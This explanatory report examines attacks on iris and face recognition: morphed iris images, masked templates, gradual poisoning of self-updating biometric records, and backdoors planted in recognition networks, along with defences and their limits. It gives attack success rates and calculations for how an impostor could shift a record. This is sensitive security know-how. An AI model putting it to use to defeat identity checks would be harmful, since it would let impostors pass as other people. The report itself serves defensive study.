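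Renu Sharma and Arun Ross tested blended iris images in a 2021 conference paper, and Sharma's doctoral thesis, *Iris Recognition* (2022), describes the experiment in detail. For each blend, they took pictures of two left eyes or two right eyes, aligned them at the edges of the pupil and the iris, stretched both to a common shape and averaged the brightness of each pixel. They made about 50,000 blends from each of two public collections, the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IITD) collection, with 224 people, and the West Virginia University (WVU) collection, with 244.

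Sharma and Ross gave the blends to three matchers and counted a success only if a blend matched both people. They set each threshold to give a false match rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000:

| Matcher | Collection | Genuine pairs accepted | Blends that matched both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| USIT, open-source, fixed wavelets | IITD | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| USIT, open-source, fixed wavelets | WVU | 94.7% | 86.0% |
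| VeriEye, commercial | IITD | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| VeriEye, commercial | WVU | 98.5% | 90.2% |
| CNN-Pairwise, neural network | IITD | 98.2% | 17.6% |
| CNN-Pairwise, neural network | WVU | 85.7% | 47.7% |

Sharma summarises the results as a success rate above 90% against all three matchers, but the neural network's rates are far lower, and USIT's rate on the WVU images is also below 90%. The results for USIT and VeriEye are still striking, since fixed wavelets give no protection against an attacker who blends two irises, which doesn't require poisoning any training.

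The neural network may not be safer by design. Sharma thinks it rejected many blends because it had little training data and so reacted badly to small changes in an image. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network accepted fewer blends from the IITD collection, where it recognised genuine pairs well.

### Why the threshold matters so much

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too loose for searching a large register. Rathgeb and Busch show what happens to blends under stricter thresholds. They blended iris codes instead of images, using the left eyes of 198 people from a CASIA collection, and made 64,489 attempts to match both people. They tested two kinds of fixed filter:

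| Threshold | Log-Gabor filter | Spline wavelet |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| False match rate of 1 in 100,000 | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Hamming distance of 0.32 | 7.5% | 4.0% |

A simplified calculation explains the sharp fall. Two unrelated codes differ at about half of their bits. Suppose a blend keeps every bit the two people share and takes half of the remaining bits from each of them. It then differs from either person's code at about a quarter of its bits. A new photograph adds errors of its own. If a fraction e of the bits changes between two images of the same eye, the distance between the blend and the new image is about

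0.75 × e + 0.25 × (1 − e) = 0.25 + 0.5e

In Karakosta and colleagues' example, two images of the same eye differed at about 16% of their bits. For that eye the formula gives 0.33, so the blend would match at their threshold of 0.35 but not at 0.32. Daugman calculated a threshold of 0.27 for searching a million records, and at that threshold the blend would match only if fewer than 4% of the bits changed between photographs.

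Rathgeb and Busch improved on this simple blend. Wherever the two codes disagreed, they kept the bit they expected to be more stable. With the log-Gabor filter and a threshold of 0.32, this raised the success rate from 1.2% for randomly chosen bits to 7.5%. They also blended every possible pair, whereas a real attacker would look for an accomplice with an unusually similar code. They call the rates alarmingly high even at a conservative threshold. That seems fair for a border gate where the attacker can choose a partner, but much less so for a national register with a stricter threshold.

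Tapia, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Creating Iris Periocular Morphed Images*, report that more than 90% of their blended images could defeat recognition systems. They used thresholds with false match rates of 1% to 10%, so their result doesn't show that the blends would work at stricter thresholds.

### Could anyone detect a blended iris?

A liveness check may not detect a blended image. Sharma tested an existing detector for prints, patterned lenses and artificial eyes on the blended images. It flagged only 9.1% of the IITD blends and 16.8% of the WVU blends. After further training on blends, it flagged 86.8% and 99.6%, while wrongly flagging 0.2% of genuine images. The blending left visible flaws outside the iris, which Sharma thinks helped the detector, but a more careful attacker could remove them.

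Tapia and colleagues trained a simpler detector on patterns of fine and coarse detail. When they set it to miss only 1% of blends, it rejected between about 5% and 30% of genuine images, depending on how they had chosen the pairs for blending. An enrolment desk could hardly use a detector that rejected so many genuine users. Tapia, Gonzalez and colleagues return to the problem in a 2025 journal article, *Are Morphed Periocular Iris Images a Threat to Iris Recognition?* BioLab's *Iris Single-image Morph Attack Detection* lets developers test detectors on 720 genuine images and 2,400 blends.

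Tapia and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no reported real attack with a blended iris. They expected such an attack to look like any other presentation attack and existing checks to catch it. This may be consistent with Sharma's result, because her detector received digital files, whereas an applicant at an enrolment desk would have to present the blend on paper or on a contact lens, and the detector might recognise the paper or the lens. An attacker who inserted the image behind the sensor would avoid that check. All these experiments were digital, so none shows whether a printed lens could reproduce a blended texture accurately enough.

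Deduplication, which searches existing records for a match to the new one, can also help. If either person already has a record, a blend close enough to match them at the scanner should also match that record during the search. The two people could avoid this only if neither had another record or if they got the blend into the database after the search. The mixed codes in *Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* can match people whose irises were not part of the mixture, so a search would probably expose them sooner.

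### A template with too little left to compare

Someone who can edit a stored template could change its mask to exclude almost every bit from comparison, leaving so few that other people's iris codes match by chance.

As an illustration, suppose that only ten independent bits remain and that the system declares a match below a distance of 0.32. A stranger then matches if three or fewer of the ten bits differ. Each bit is as likely to differ as to agree, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The number of outcomes with zero, one, two or three differences is

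1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176

The chance of a match is therefore 176/1,024, or about 17%. Trying several rotations raises that chance. If seven rotations behaved like independent attempts, it would be about 73%.

An attacker could hardly get such a template through deduplication, because in a register of a million people it would match about 170,000 existing records at a single alignment. It would have to enter the database after the duplicate search, or be enrolled in a system that only makes one-to-one comparisons and so never searches for duplicates. In a one-to-many system, it would soon attract attention because it would keep matching unrelated people.

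One remedy is to require a minimum number of usable bits, both at enrolment and in each comparison. Daugman's ratio is 2,048 stored bits to 249 independent ones, so ten independent bits correspond to only about 80 stored bits, and software could easily spot a template with so few usable bits. However, a strict minimum also rejects some honest people whose eyelids cover much of the iris.

Another remedy is score normalisation, which adjusts the distance according to how many bits went into it. Chance distances spread out around 0.5 in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent bits compared. If N is the number in a typical comparison, the system can use

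adjusted distance = 0.5 − (0.5 − raw distance) × √(n / N)

With n = 10 and N = 249, the adjustment raises a raw distance of 0.30 to 0.46, which is far from a match. Even if all ten bits agreed, the adjusted distance would be 0.40. At a threshold of 0.32, the adjustment also means that a match requires at least 33 independent bits.

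## Can repeated updates turn a genuine record into an impostor's?

Some biometric systems add to a person's record when they recognise that person. An impostor who gets slightly altered samples accepted may be able to shift the record towards their own face or eye until it matches them without any disguise. In simulations with face photographs, most attacks succeeded within ten attempts when the attacker knew which neural network the system used. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on irises, although Apple's Vision Pro headset updates its users' iris records automatically. Unlike a false enrolment, this attack starts from a genuine record and needs no dishonest operator.

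### How a record updates itself

Enrolment captures a person on one day, in one lighting condition. Later samples differ because the lighting, the person's pose or the person has changed, so a system that never updates its record of someone may start to reject them. Template update keeps the record current without everyone having to enrol again.

In self-update, the system compares a new sample with the record as usual. If the similarity passes an update threshold, the system assumes the sample is genuine and adds it to the record. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) describes this threshold as very conservative, because a looser one could let impostors into the record. But a strict threshold also rejects the samples that differ most from the record, which the system could learn the most from. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, products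 generally use the same threshold for updating as for granting access. Some require more proof of identity before they update a record. Windows Hello, for example, requires a PIN or password.

Systems also differ in how they use the samples they collect. One design averages them into a single template, while another stores them separately and compares each new sample with the nearest stored one. Either design can keep old samples indefinitely or drop them as new ones arrive.

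### How far accepted samples can move a record

Suppose that a sample is a single number and the record is the average of ten enrolled samples, which is 0. The system accepts any sample within 0.5 of the average, so it rejects the impostor's own sample, which is 0.8. It would accept that sample if the average moved to 0.3.

The impostor can move it by submitting altered samples that lie exactly at the edge of acceptance, 0.5 beyond wherever the average is at the time. The first such sample is one of eleven, so it moves the average by 0.5/11. The second is one of twelve and moves it by 0.5/12. After nine additions, the average has reached

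0.5 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/19) ≈ 0.31

and the system accepts the impostor's unaltered sample. Eight additions would have moved the average only to 0.28. With five enrolled samples instead of ten, each addition counts for more, and five are enough:

0.5 × (1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10) ≈ 0.32

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived this sum for software that learns what normal network traffic looks like. They proved that samples at the edge of acceptance, in the direction of the target, move the average fastest. After i additions to n initial samples, the average has moved by at most ln(1 + i/n) acceptance radii. The logarithm helps the defender because each further step of equal size requires more samples than the last.

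This protection depends on keeping old samples. Suppose that the system instead holds the number of samples at n, removing one sample's worth of the current average for each sample it adds. Every addition then counts for 1/n, and the average moves by i/n radii, with no slowing down. The next table applies both formulas to an impostor at 0.8:

| Acceptance radius | Ten enrolled, old samples kept | Ten enrolled, old samples dropped | Five enrolled, old samples kept | Five enrolled, old samples dropped |
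|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 17 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 30 | 106 | 15 |

A stricter threshold helps far more when the system keeps everything. But such a system also adapts very slowly to real changes in its owner, which defeats much of the purpose of updating.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that only the attacker uses the system during the attack. In practice, the owner's samples pull the average back. In the first example, one genuine sample at 0 would move the average from 0.309 to 0.294 and make the system reject the impostor again, so an attacker would need to go well past the minimum.

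Kloft and Laskov also worked out what happens when genuine and malicious samples arrive in a random mixture and the system drops old samples. If a share ν of the samples comes from the attacker, the average displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. The impostor at 0.8 needs a displacement of 0.6 radii, so the attacker would have to supply at least 37.5% of the samples. Someone who supplied one in ten would on average move the record by no more than 0.11 radii. This result assumes that the system continues to accept all genuine samples. It also assumes random mixing, and an attacker who borrows a device for an afternoon could submit all the altered samples in a row.

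The owner's samples offer no such protection if the system compares each new sample with the nearest stored one. In the example, one sample added at 0.5 is 0.3 away from the impostor, so the system accepts the impostor immediately. Later genuine samples don't dilute the added sample, which stays until the system deletes it.

A real attacker also has much less control than the calculation assumes. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker can influence them only by changing what the camera captures. They may not know where the record lies or how close a sample must be to be accepted, and each rejected attempt may arouse suspicion.

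### The first attacks on face records

The first paper to apply this idea to biometrics appears to be *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues. They photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam and built a simple face verifier that stored the average of ten images per person. The verifier used principal component analysis, an older method that describes a face by how it differs from the average face along a few main directions.

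The simulated attacker knew everything about the system, including the victim's stored average and the thresholds for access and updates. Biggio and colleagues made the update threshold stricter than the access threshold, so that it admitted no impostors in their validation data. They then tried all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim on a system that dropped old samples. After five altered samples, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10 to 20% of the time, compared with about 1% before the attack. After ten, the rate approached 50% for most victims. Most attacks needed 10 to 20 samples to replace the victim's average completely.

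By ten samples, however, the system had begun to reject many victims, who would probably have noticed and enrolled again. Keeping old samples slowed the attack considerably but didn't stop it. Starting with five images per person instead of ten roughly halved the number of samples the attacker needed, as the formulas predict.

The verifier was poor even before the attack, rejecting several users more than half the time. Its update threshold was so strict that most people's records never updated in ordinary use, yet it still didn't keep the attacker out. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), extended the attack to records with several templates, other matchers and attackers who knew less.

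### One photograph and several pairs of glasses

Lovisotto and colleagues gave their attacker more realistic limits. The attacker can stand in front of the camera but can't bypass it by inserting images directly, alter the stored record or interfere with the network's training. The attacker has one photograph of the victim that was not used for enrolment, and doesn't know the record or its boundary. The aim is to get the system to accept the attacker's bare face after few visits and few rejected attempts, without inconveniencing the victim.

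The attacker wears coloured glasses with a pattern calculated to shift their embedding part of the way towards the victim's, far enough for the system to accept and store it. This moves the victim's record towards the attacker, so each new pair of glasses can leave more of the attacker's own face in the embedding. The attacker first practises on other people whose pictures are available, to guess where the system's acceptance boundary lies.

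Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on three face networks: FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. They took 500 people from a public collection, used 100 to set the thresholds, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from the rest. Each victim's record began with ten images, and the system kept every sample it added. An attack counted as a success once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses.

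The way the system used its stored samples made a large difference. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks when the attacker knew the network:

| Comparison with the record | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
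| Nearest sample, recent samples count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Learned boundary | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Learned boundary, recent samples count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The learned boundary comes from a one-class support vector machine, a small classifier fitted to each user's samples. Every combination exceeded 70% by the tenth attempt, and these figures include attempts the system rejected. The high rates for nearest-sample comparison are consistent with the one-dimensional example, in which a single addition was enough.

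If the attacker calculated the glasses on a different network from the one in use, success after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%, with about 15% overall. Most failures happened because the system never accepted the glasses. This attacker still had some help, because the researchers fitted the guess about the boundary to the target system. An attacker without access to a similar device would presumably do worse.

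The attacker joins the victim in the record instead of replacing them, so the victims would have noticed little. False rejections of the victim and false acceptances of other people hardly changed, apart from a small rise in the latter with the learned boundary. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier attacks mainly to the larger starting record and to keeping old samples.

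Two features of the tests probably make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally instead of photographing people wearing them. They also set each threshold at the system's equal error rate, which was between 0.9% and 3.0%. A phone or border gate would use a much stricter threshold, and the one-dimensional table suggests how much harder that could make the attack.

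### Watching for updates that all point the same way

Poisoned samples have to move the record towards one particular person, whereas genuine samples should scatter more. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector from this difference. For each update, it takes the direction from the record's average to the new sample, then calculates the cosine of the angle between that direction and the previous one:

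cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means two successive updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the value is above a chosen limit, the system removes the suspicious samples from the record.

Genuine updates can also share a direction. If a man grows a beard, for example, his new samples will differ from his record in the same way. The researchers therefore tested about 1.13 million genuine updates, grouped by what the pictures had in common, and report equal error rates of about 7 to 14%. Depending on the network, the rate was 4.0 to 6.3% for pose, 4.5 to 7.1% for age, 4.8 to 7.6% for facial hair and 11.3 to 14.6% for glasses. Sunglasses seem to have caused much of the error, since they shift every picture of a person in a similar way.

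With the limit set at the equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. A miss rate of 7% per comparison would mean catching about 93% of attacks at the first comparison and 99.5% after two, so the 99% figure shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a single check. It also comes from the system that averages its samples. Where the system compares each new sample with the nearest stored one, many attackers would already be accepted after one injection, before there was a second direction to compare.

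The false alarms are a serious drawback. FaceNet's false alarm rate was 7.7% with all the variations together. At that rate, a genuine user would have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 comparisons, if the comparisons were independent. Attacks are presumably rare. If one comparison in 10,000 involved an attack, the detector would raise more than 800 false alarms for every correct one.

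The effect of a false alarm on a genuine user depends on how the system responds. Removing the flagged samples doesn't lock anyone out, but it stops the record from adapting. This happens most often to people whose appearance has changed in a consistent way, who need the update most. Asking for a passcode would delay a phone owner by a few seconds, but a refugee collecting cash may have no passcode to enter. A designer could raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss more attacks.

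An attacker might also avoid the detector by waiting for the owner to use the device between injections. The detector compares the directions of consecutive updates, and the direction of a poisoned update might look unrelated to that of the genuine one before it. Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test this.

### Do irises change enough to need updating?

Researchers have disputed for more than a decade whether an iris record ages. *Linear regression analysis of template aging in iris biometrics* (2018) summarises a study by Baker and colleagues that found larger Hamming distances between images taken four years apart than between images taken a short time apart. Two collections made at the University of Notre Dame seemed to show false rejections rising over time.

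*IREX VI*, a 2013 NIST report by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, found no evidence of widespread iris ageing. Its best estimate came from 7,876 travellers who had each used a Canadian border scheme at least 40 times over four to nine years. Their average Hamming distance rose by about 0.0000008 a day, or 0.003 in ten years. For comparison, one person's distance typically varies by about 0.04 in routine use, and using different cameras for enrolment and recognition adds about 0.05.

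Tabassi and colleagues also re-examined the Notre Dame images and attributed most of the apparent ageing to differences in pupil size. Pupils were systematically smaller in the later pictures of one collection, and unwrapping doesn't fully correct for such differences. When they adjusted for pupil size and the visible area of the iris, the trend largely disappeared in that collection, though less completely in the older one.

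Kevin Bowyer and Estefan Ortiz replied with a paper on methodological errors in the NIST analysis, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging*. Grother, Matey and Quinn of NIST rejected all seven of their criticisms as irrelevant, mistaken or too small to matter. The journal *IET Biometrics* published both sides, according to NIST's *IREX VI homepage*.

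Even in children, who might be expected to change more, original records rarely failed to match later images. In *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025) followed 276 children from one town in New York State who enrolled at ages 4 to 12. They compared later images with the original ones for up to eight and a half years, without updating the records. Fewer than 0.5% of genuine comparisons failed at any interval, and all 203 failures came from 26 children who were hard to photograph.

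The commercial matcher, VeriEye, showed a decline that the researchers attribute to the children's development and age at enrolment. The open-source matcher, OpenIris, showed real drift, with the distance rising by 0.023 to 0.028 over eight years. That is about ten times the rate in the Canadian adults, though the cameras and software differed. The low failure rate also depended on loosening the OpenIris threshold from 0.35 to 0.42, a value the researchers chose using the same images. At 0.35, OpenIris failed 2.65% of the time.

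On this evidence, ageing is little reason to update adults' iris records often. Changes in pupil size are a better reason, because they happen within seconds and a record that contains both small and large pupils should match more reliably. These changes could also cause false alarms in a direction-based detector. Someone who usually unlocks a device in a dark room would produce a run of samples with wide pupils, which might shift the embedding consistently in one direction, much as sunglasses do.

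### Which iris systems update their records?

National and border schemes rely on scheduled re-enrolment. Aadhaar requires new biometrics at ages 5 and 15, and Canada's NEXUS programme for registered travellers works in five-year cycles, according to Venkataswamy and colleagues, who think longer intervals would be safe for most children. Re-enrolment replaces the record on an official occasion instead of updating it with accepted samples, so the drift calculation doesn't apply. It carries the same risk of a false record as first enrolment, and Tabassi and colleagues advise against collecting a replacement enrolment without an attendant.

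Optic ID, the iris recognition system in Apple's Vision Pro, updates itself. According to Apple's *Optic ID matching security*, it saves new mathematical representations from some unlock attempts if they seem useful for future matching, for instance because they show more of the iris or a different pupil size. Apple's support page *About Optic ID advanced technology* says the update follows a successful authentication.

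Neither document gives the update threshold, the number of samples a record can hold, the rule for dropping old ones, or any check on the direction of change. Those details determine how easily a record could drift. But Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock the device is less than 1 in 1,000,000 with both eyes enrolled, which implies a far stricter threshold than any in the face experiments. Optic ID also uses a neural network to detect fakes and requires a passcode after five consecutive failures.

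That last limit would do more to stop attackers who don't know the network, because they would fail much more often and soon reach the passcode screen. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker got about 80% of the glasses accepted when they knew the network and the guess about the boundary applied, so five failures in a row would be very unlikely.

### What drift would mean for an iris code

A system that updates iris codes might store several for each person and judge a new scan by its distance from the closest one. The attacker would then need a series of patterns leading from the victim's code to their own, each close enough to the previous one for the system to accept and store it.

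The calculation for a blended iris extends to such a chain. If neighbouring patterns differ at a fraction d of their bits, and a fraction e changes between two images of the same pattern, the expected distance between neighbours is

d + e × (1 − 2d)

With the 16% of changed bits in Karakosta and colleagues' example, the distances would be:

| Intermediate patterns | Bits that differ between neighbours | Expected distance |
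|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 |
| One | 25% | 0.33 |
| Two | 16.7% | 0.27 |
| Three | 12.5% | 0.25 |

A single intermediate pattern is a blended iris. In a system that updates itself, two intermediate patterns could get past a threshold of 0.32, and three could get past the 0.27 that Daugman gives for a register of a million. A stricter threshold would therefore require more intermediate patterns but would not necessarily prevent the attack.

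This is a simplified calculation, and the physical obstacles look greater than they do for faces. Instead of glasses, the attacker would probably need a series of printed contact lenses, each accurate enough to reproduce a chosen texture and pass the liveness check. To design the first one, they would need a good infrared picture of the victim's eye. With that picture and a lens that accurate, they could copy the victim's iris and unlock the device directly. Poisoning the record would be worth the extra work only if they wanted to unlock the device later without a lens.

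## Can poisoned training data or a backdoored model be found and repaired?

A developer who holds the training images has a fair chance of finding crude poisoning, and one with enough clean images may be able to remove a backdoor from a model supplied by someone else by retraining it. But researchers have tested these methods on faces, objects and speech, and hardly at all on irises. The tests also rarely include an attacker who knew which defence to expect.

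### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Ordinary accuracy tests use only images without the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) treats passing such a test as one of the two goals of a backdoor attack. The other is a high attack success rate, which the attacker measures on images that carry the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't create those images, and testing on more clean images doesn't help because none of them activates the backdoor.

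### What a spot check can find

A developer could look at the training images instead. If a share p of them is poisoned and an inspector looks at n images chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains no poisoned image is

(1 − p)^n

With 0.1% of the images poisoned, a check of 1,000 images contains none of them about 37% of the time.

| Share poisoned | Chance that 1,000 random images include none | Images needed for a 95% chance of including one |
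|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 61% | about 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |

The row for 0.05% matters most, because that was the lowest rate at which Le Roux and colleagues' backdoor worked on a face network. The figures assume that the inspector recognises every poisoned image. If the inspector recognises only half, the chance of finding none at the 0.1% rate rises from 37% to 61%.

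Iris collections are small enough for a person to inspect every image. One person spending ten seconds on each of the 286,649 images used to develop ArcIris would finish in about 20 working weeks. That person could see a sticker or a patterned lens, but would find it much harder to tell that a label names the wrong person.

A developer could check the labels with fixed Gabor filters, which can't contain a backdoor. Software would use them to compare all the images filed under each eye and pull out any image that matches none of the others. With about 104 images per eye, this would take roughly 15 million comparisons, far fewer than the 107 million that Karakosta and colleagues ran. The check should catch an attack that files many different eyes under one label, but it would miss correctly labelled images with a trigger. An opaque lens might also cause the filters to match different eyes,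 and the segmentation would have to be trustworthy. Nobody appears to have tested this suggestion against poisoning.

### Keeping track of where images came from

Provenance is the record of who captured an image, who labelled it and who has changed it since. It is useful mainly after something goes wrong. If one contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove everything that person supplied and retrain.

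Hashing can reveal whether files were changed as they passed from one holder to the next. The publisher runs each file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if the file is altered even slightly. The developer repeats the calculation on the downloaded copy and compares the results. The publisher has to protect the list of fingerprints from tampering, for example with a digital signature, and the list should cover the identity labels and iris masks as well as the pictures.

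A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher listed its hash. The hashes will still match if a contributor poisoned the images before publication, or if the provider of a pretrained model planted a backdoor in it. Hashing the files on disk would also miss Al-qudah and colleagues' attack, which alters the copy in the computer's memory during training.

### Looking for two groups under one label

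Activation clustering, a method from 2018, starts by training a network on the suspect data. The developer then takes all the images with one label, records the values each produces in the network's last hidden layer, and uses those values to split the images into two groups. If the images are clean, the split tends to be arbitrary and the groups overlap. If some carry a trigger, the network has learned to assign the same label from two different sets of features, and the triggered images tend to form a smaller, separate group. The developer inspects or removes that group and retrains the network.

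Yao and colleagues point out that this requires the full training data, including the poisoned part. A customer who received only a finished model doesn't have that data.

Spectral signatures, also from 2018, use the same data but give each image a score. Let r be the list of feature values for one image, m the average list for its label, and v the direction in which the images with that label vary most. The score is

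score = ((r − m) · v)²

Poisoned images should lie far from the average in that direction and so receive high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. The detector for suspicious template updates is based on a similar idea, that poisoned samples share a direction.

The method depends on poisoned images being a minority under their label. Suppose that a label has ten images, that ordinary ones lie at 0 along v, and that triggered ones lie at 5:

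| Triggered images among the ten | Average | Score of an ordinary image | Score of a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The scores clearly separate the genuine images from the poisoned ones when two images contain the trigger. With five, the scores are useless, and with six, a developer who relied on them would discard the genuine images and keep the poisoned ones.

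### Do iris collections have enough images per eye?

Guo and colleagues distinguish the share of poisoned images in the whole collection from the share within one class, and in iris data the two can differ greatly. If an attacker added 143 images to an eye with about 104, the average in the ArcIris collection, the added images would make up 0.05% of all images but about 58% of the images for that eye. The spectral score would then flag the wrong images. However, simply counting the images for each eye might reveal the attack, because that eye would have about 247.

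Small classes also weaken the statistics by limiting how many directions of variation they can measure. The CASIA collection that Yao and colleagues used has about 16 images per person, while a face embedding may have 512 numbers. Sixteen points can differ from their average in at most 15 directions, and the strongest of these may well reflect pupil size, eyelids or blur. Other collections are less limited, such as the one Al-qudah and colleagues used, which has nearly 800 images per person.

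Having many classes adds to the problem. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean classes would flag about 138 of the 2,759 eyes in the ArcIris collection. The developer could drop them all and lose only a modest amount of data. Missed poison is the bigger worry, because a test adjusted to flag fewer clean eyes would miss more poisoned ones.

An attacker can also spread the poisoned images across many labels. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned some networks by adding a trigger to random faces and shuffling their identity labels, so that no single label collected the poison. They were trying to create a master face, which failed. But when tested on their own, the networks matched 95.5% to 100% of pairs in which both people wore the trigger. In a complete system, the MobileFaceNet version matched only 2.4% of these pairs with the small square and 61.4% with a patterned mask. If such an attack also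 worked at a low poisoning rate, most labels would contain one poisoned image or none, and clustering label by label would find no group of poisoned images.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Someone who has a model but not its training data can look for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, goes through a classifier's outputs one by one. For each person, it searches for the smallest change that, when applied to any clean image, makes the classifier give that person's name:

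classification error for the chosen name + λ × size of the change

Suppose it takes a patch of 900 pixels to make the model identify every image as Anna and 850 to make it identify every image as Ben, but only 40 for Carl. The small patch for Carl is suspicious, because a backdoor would let so few pixels change the result. The developer can also use the recovered patch to remove the backdoor, for example by training the model to ignore the patch.

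The search needs some clean images and must run once for each person the classifier can identify. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tried it only on a ten-class dataset in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* because the computation grows with the number of classes. A classifier for 520 people, like the one in Yao and colleagues' iris test, would need 520 searches.

An ordinary search of this kind may produce a scattered pattern that nobody could wear. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, added a second stage that compares the rough pattern with a collection of pictures of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches. Their method finds the position and size at which each object best fits the pattern, pastes the object onto clean faces there, and ranks the objects by how often they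 fool the classifier. The defender's collection contained objects similar to the attacker's but not identical.

For 50 face classifiers, each with one wearable trigger, the method's first five suggestions included the right type and colour of object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying every object at many positions and sizes. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the method's success rate fell to 20%, although the pairs it suggested still fooled the classifiers 89% of the time on average.

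Deciding whether a model has a backdoor proved harder. In a test with ten clean and ten poisoned networks, Raj and colleagues report catching 94% of the poisoned ones while flagging half of the clean ones. A single pass over ten networks can't give 94%, so the figure presumably comes from repeated runs. At those rates, if one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. They suggest that some false alarms reveal accidental backdoors, which is plausible because a clean network can also react strongly to a pair of glasses, but this doesn't help a customer decide whether to reject a model. The main experiments did not test an attacker who knew the defence and chose an object unlike any in the defender's collection.

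### Four defences against the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues ran the most relevant repair tests on their latent backdoor, which ties a trigger to a network's internal features so that the backdoor survives when a customer adapts the network. They tested faces instead of irises because the attack had worked best on faces.

Neural Cleanse couldn't examine the pretrained model because it had no output for the target person. On the adapted model, it recovered a pattern that looked quite different from the real trigger. Yao and colleagues think this is because the method searches for patterns that change the model's final output, while the latent backdoor acts on an intermediate layer. They judged the method by how closely the pattern resembled the trigger, which is a stricter standard than whether it identified the targeted person.

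Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor relies on neurons that such images don't activate. The developer then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Fine-pruning had no noticeable effect on the backdoor in the pretrained model. In the adapted model, the attack began to weaken only after a quarter of the neurons had been removed, and by the time pruning defeated it, accuracy had fallen from above 90% to below 11.5%.

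Blurring each image before recognition weakened the trigger faster than it lowered accuracy, but enough blurring to bring the attack success rate below 20% also pushed accuracy below 65%. Accuracy would probably fall more for irises, because a matcher depends on fine texture that blurring removes.

Retraining more layers stopped the attack. The backdoor was in layer 14 of 16, and the attack success rate dropped to zero when the customer retrained any earlier layer. A customer doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, so retraining every layer is the safe choice, but accuracy fell as Yao and colleagues retrained more layers on the same limited data. They suggest that a customer could test the attack on the downloaded model, find the earliest layer at which it works, and retrain from there.

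That advice assumes the real attacker is no more capable than the customer. Yao and colleagues couldn't plant an effective backdoor before layer 14, but they say an attacker with more data and computing power might. They didn't test an attacker who expected the customer to retrain extra layers.

How practical this defence is depends on how much data the user has. A company with 160 phone pictures, as in Yao and colleagues' volunteer test, could hardly retrain 16 layers, while a developer with a dataset as large as ArcIris's might not need a pretrained network.

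### Do newer repairs work better?

Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments. They planted eight kinds of backdoor in four types of network by poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, which came from two sets of everyday object pictures and one of traffic signs. They gave the defender the model and 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, but none of the poisoned images.

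No pruning method had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Among methods that adjust the weights instead of removing neurons, only FT-SAM and SAU improved on plain retraining with clean images. FT-SAM looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. SAU searches for image changes that fool the original and the repaired model in the same way, and trains the model to resist them. Both lost somewhat more accuracy on clean images than plain retraining did.

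Stopping the attack doesn't always make the model recognise a triggered image correctly. Dunnett and colleagues measured this separately:

recovery loss = (accuracy before repair − accuracy on triggered images after repair) / accuracy before repair

If a model was right 90% of the time before repair and identifies 63% of triggered images correctly afterwards, the recovery loss is 0.3. Most methods did poorly on this measure, including FT-SAM and SAU. On a watch-list, a person wearing the trigger would no longer pass as the attacker's chosen identity, but the system might still fail to recognise them, so much of the problem could remain.

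Two other results are discouraging for iris systems. FT-SAM and the other methods that performed similarly to plain retraining worked less well with few clean images per class, though SAU was less affected and pruning was generally steadier. Most of the better methods also did worse as the number of classes grew, and the largest dataset had only 200 classes, while an iris collection may have thousands of eyes.

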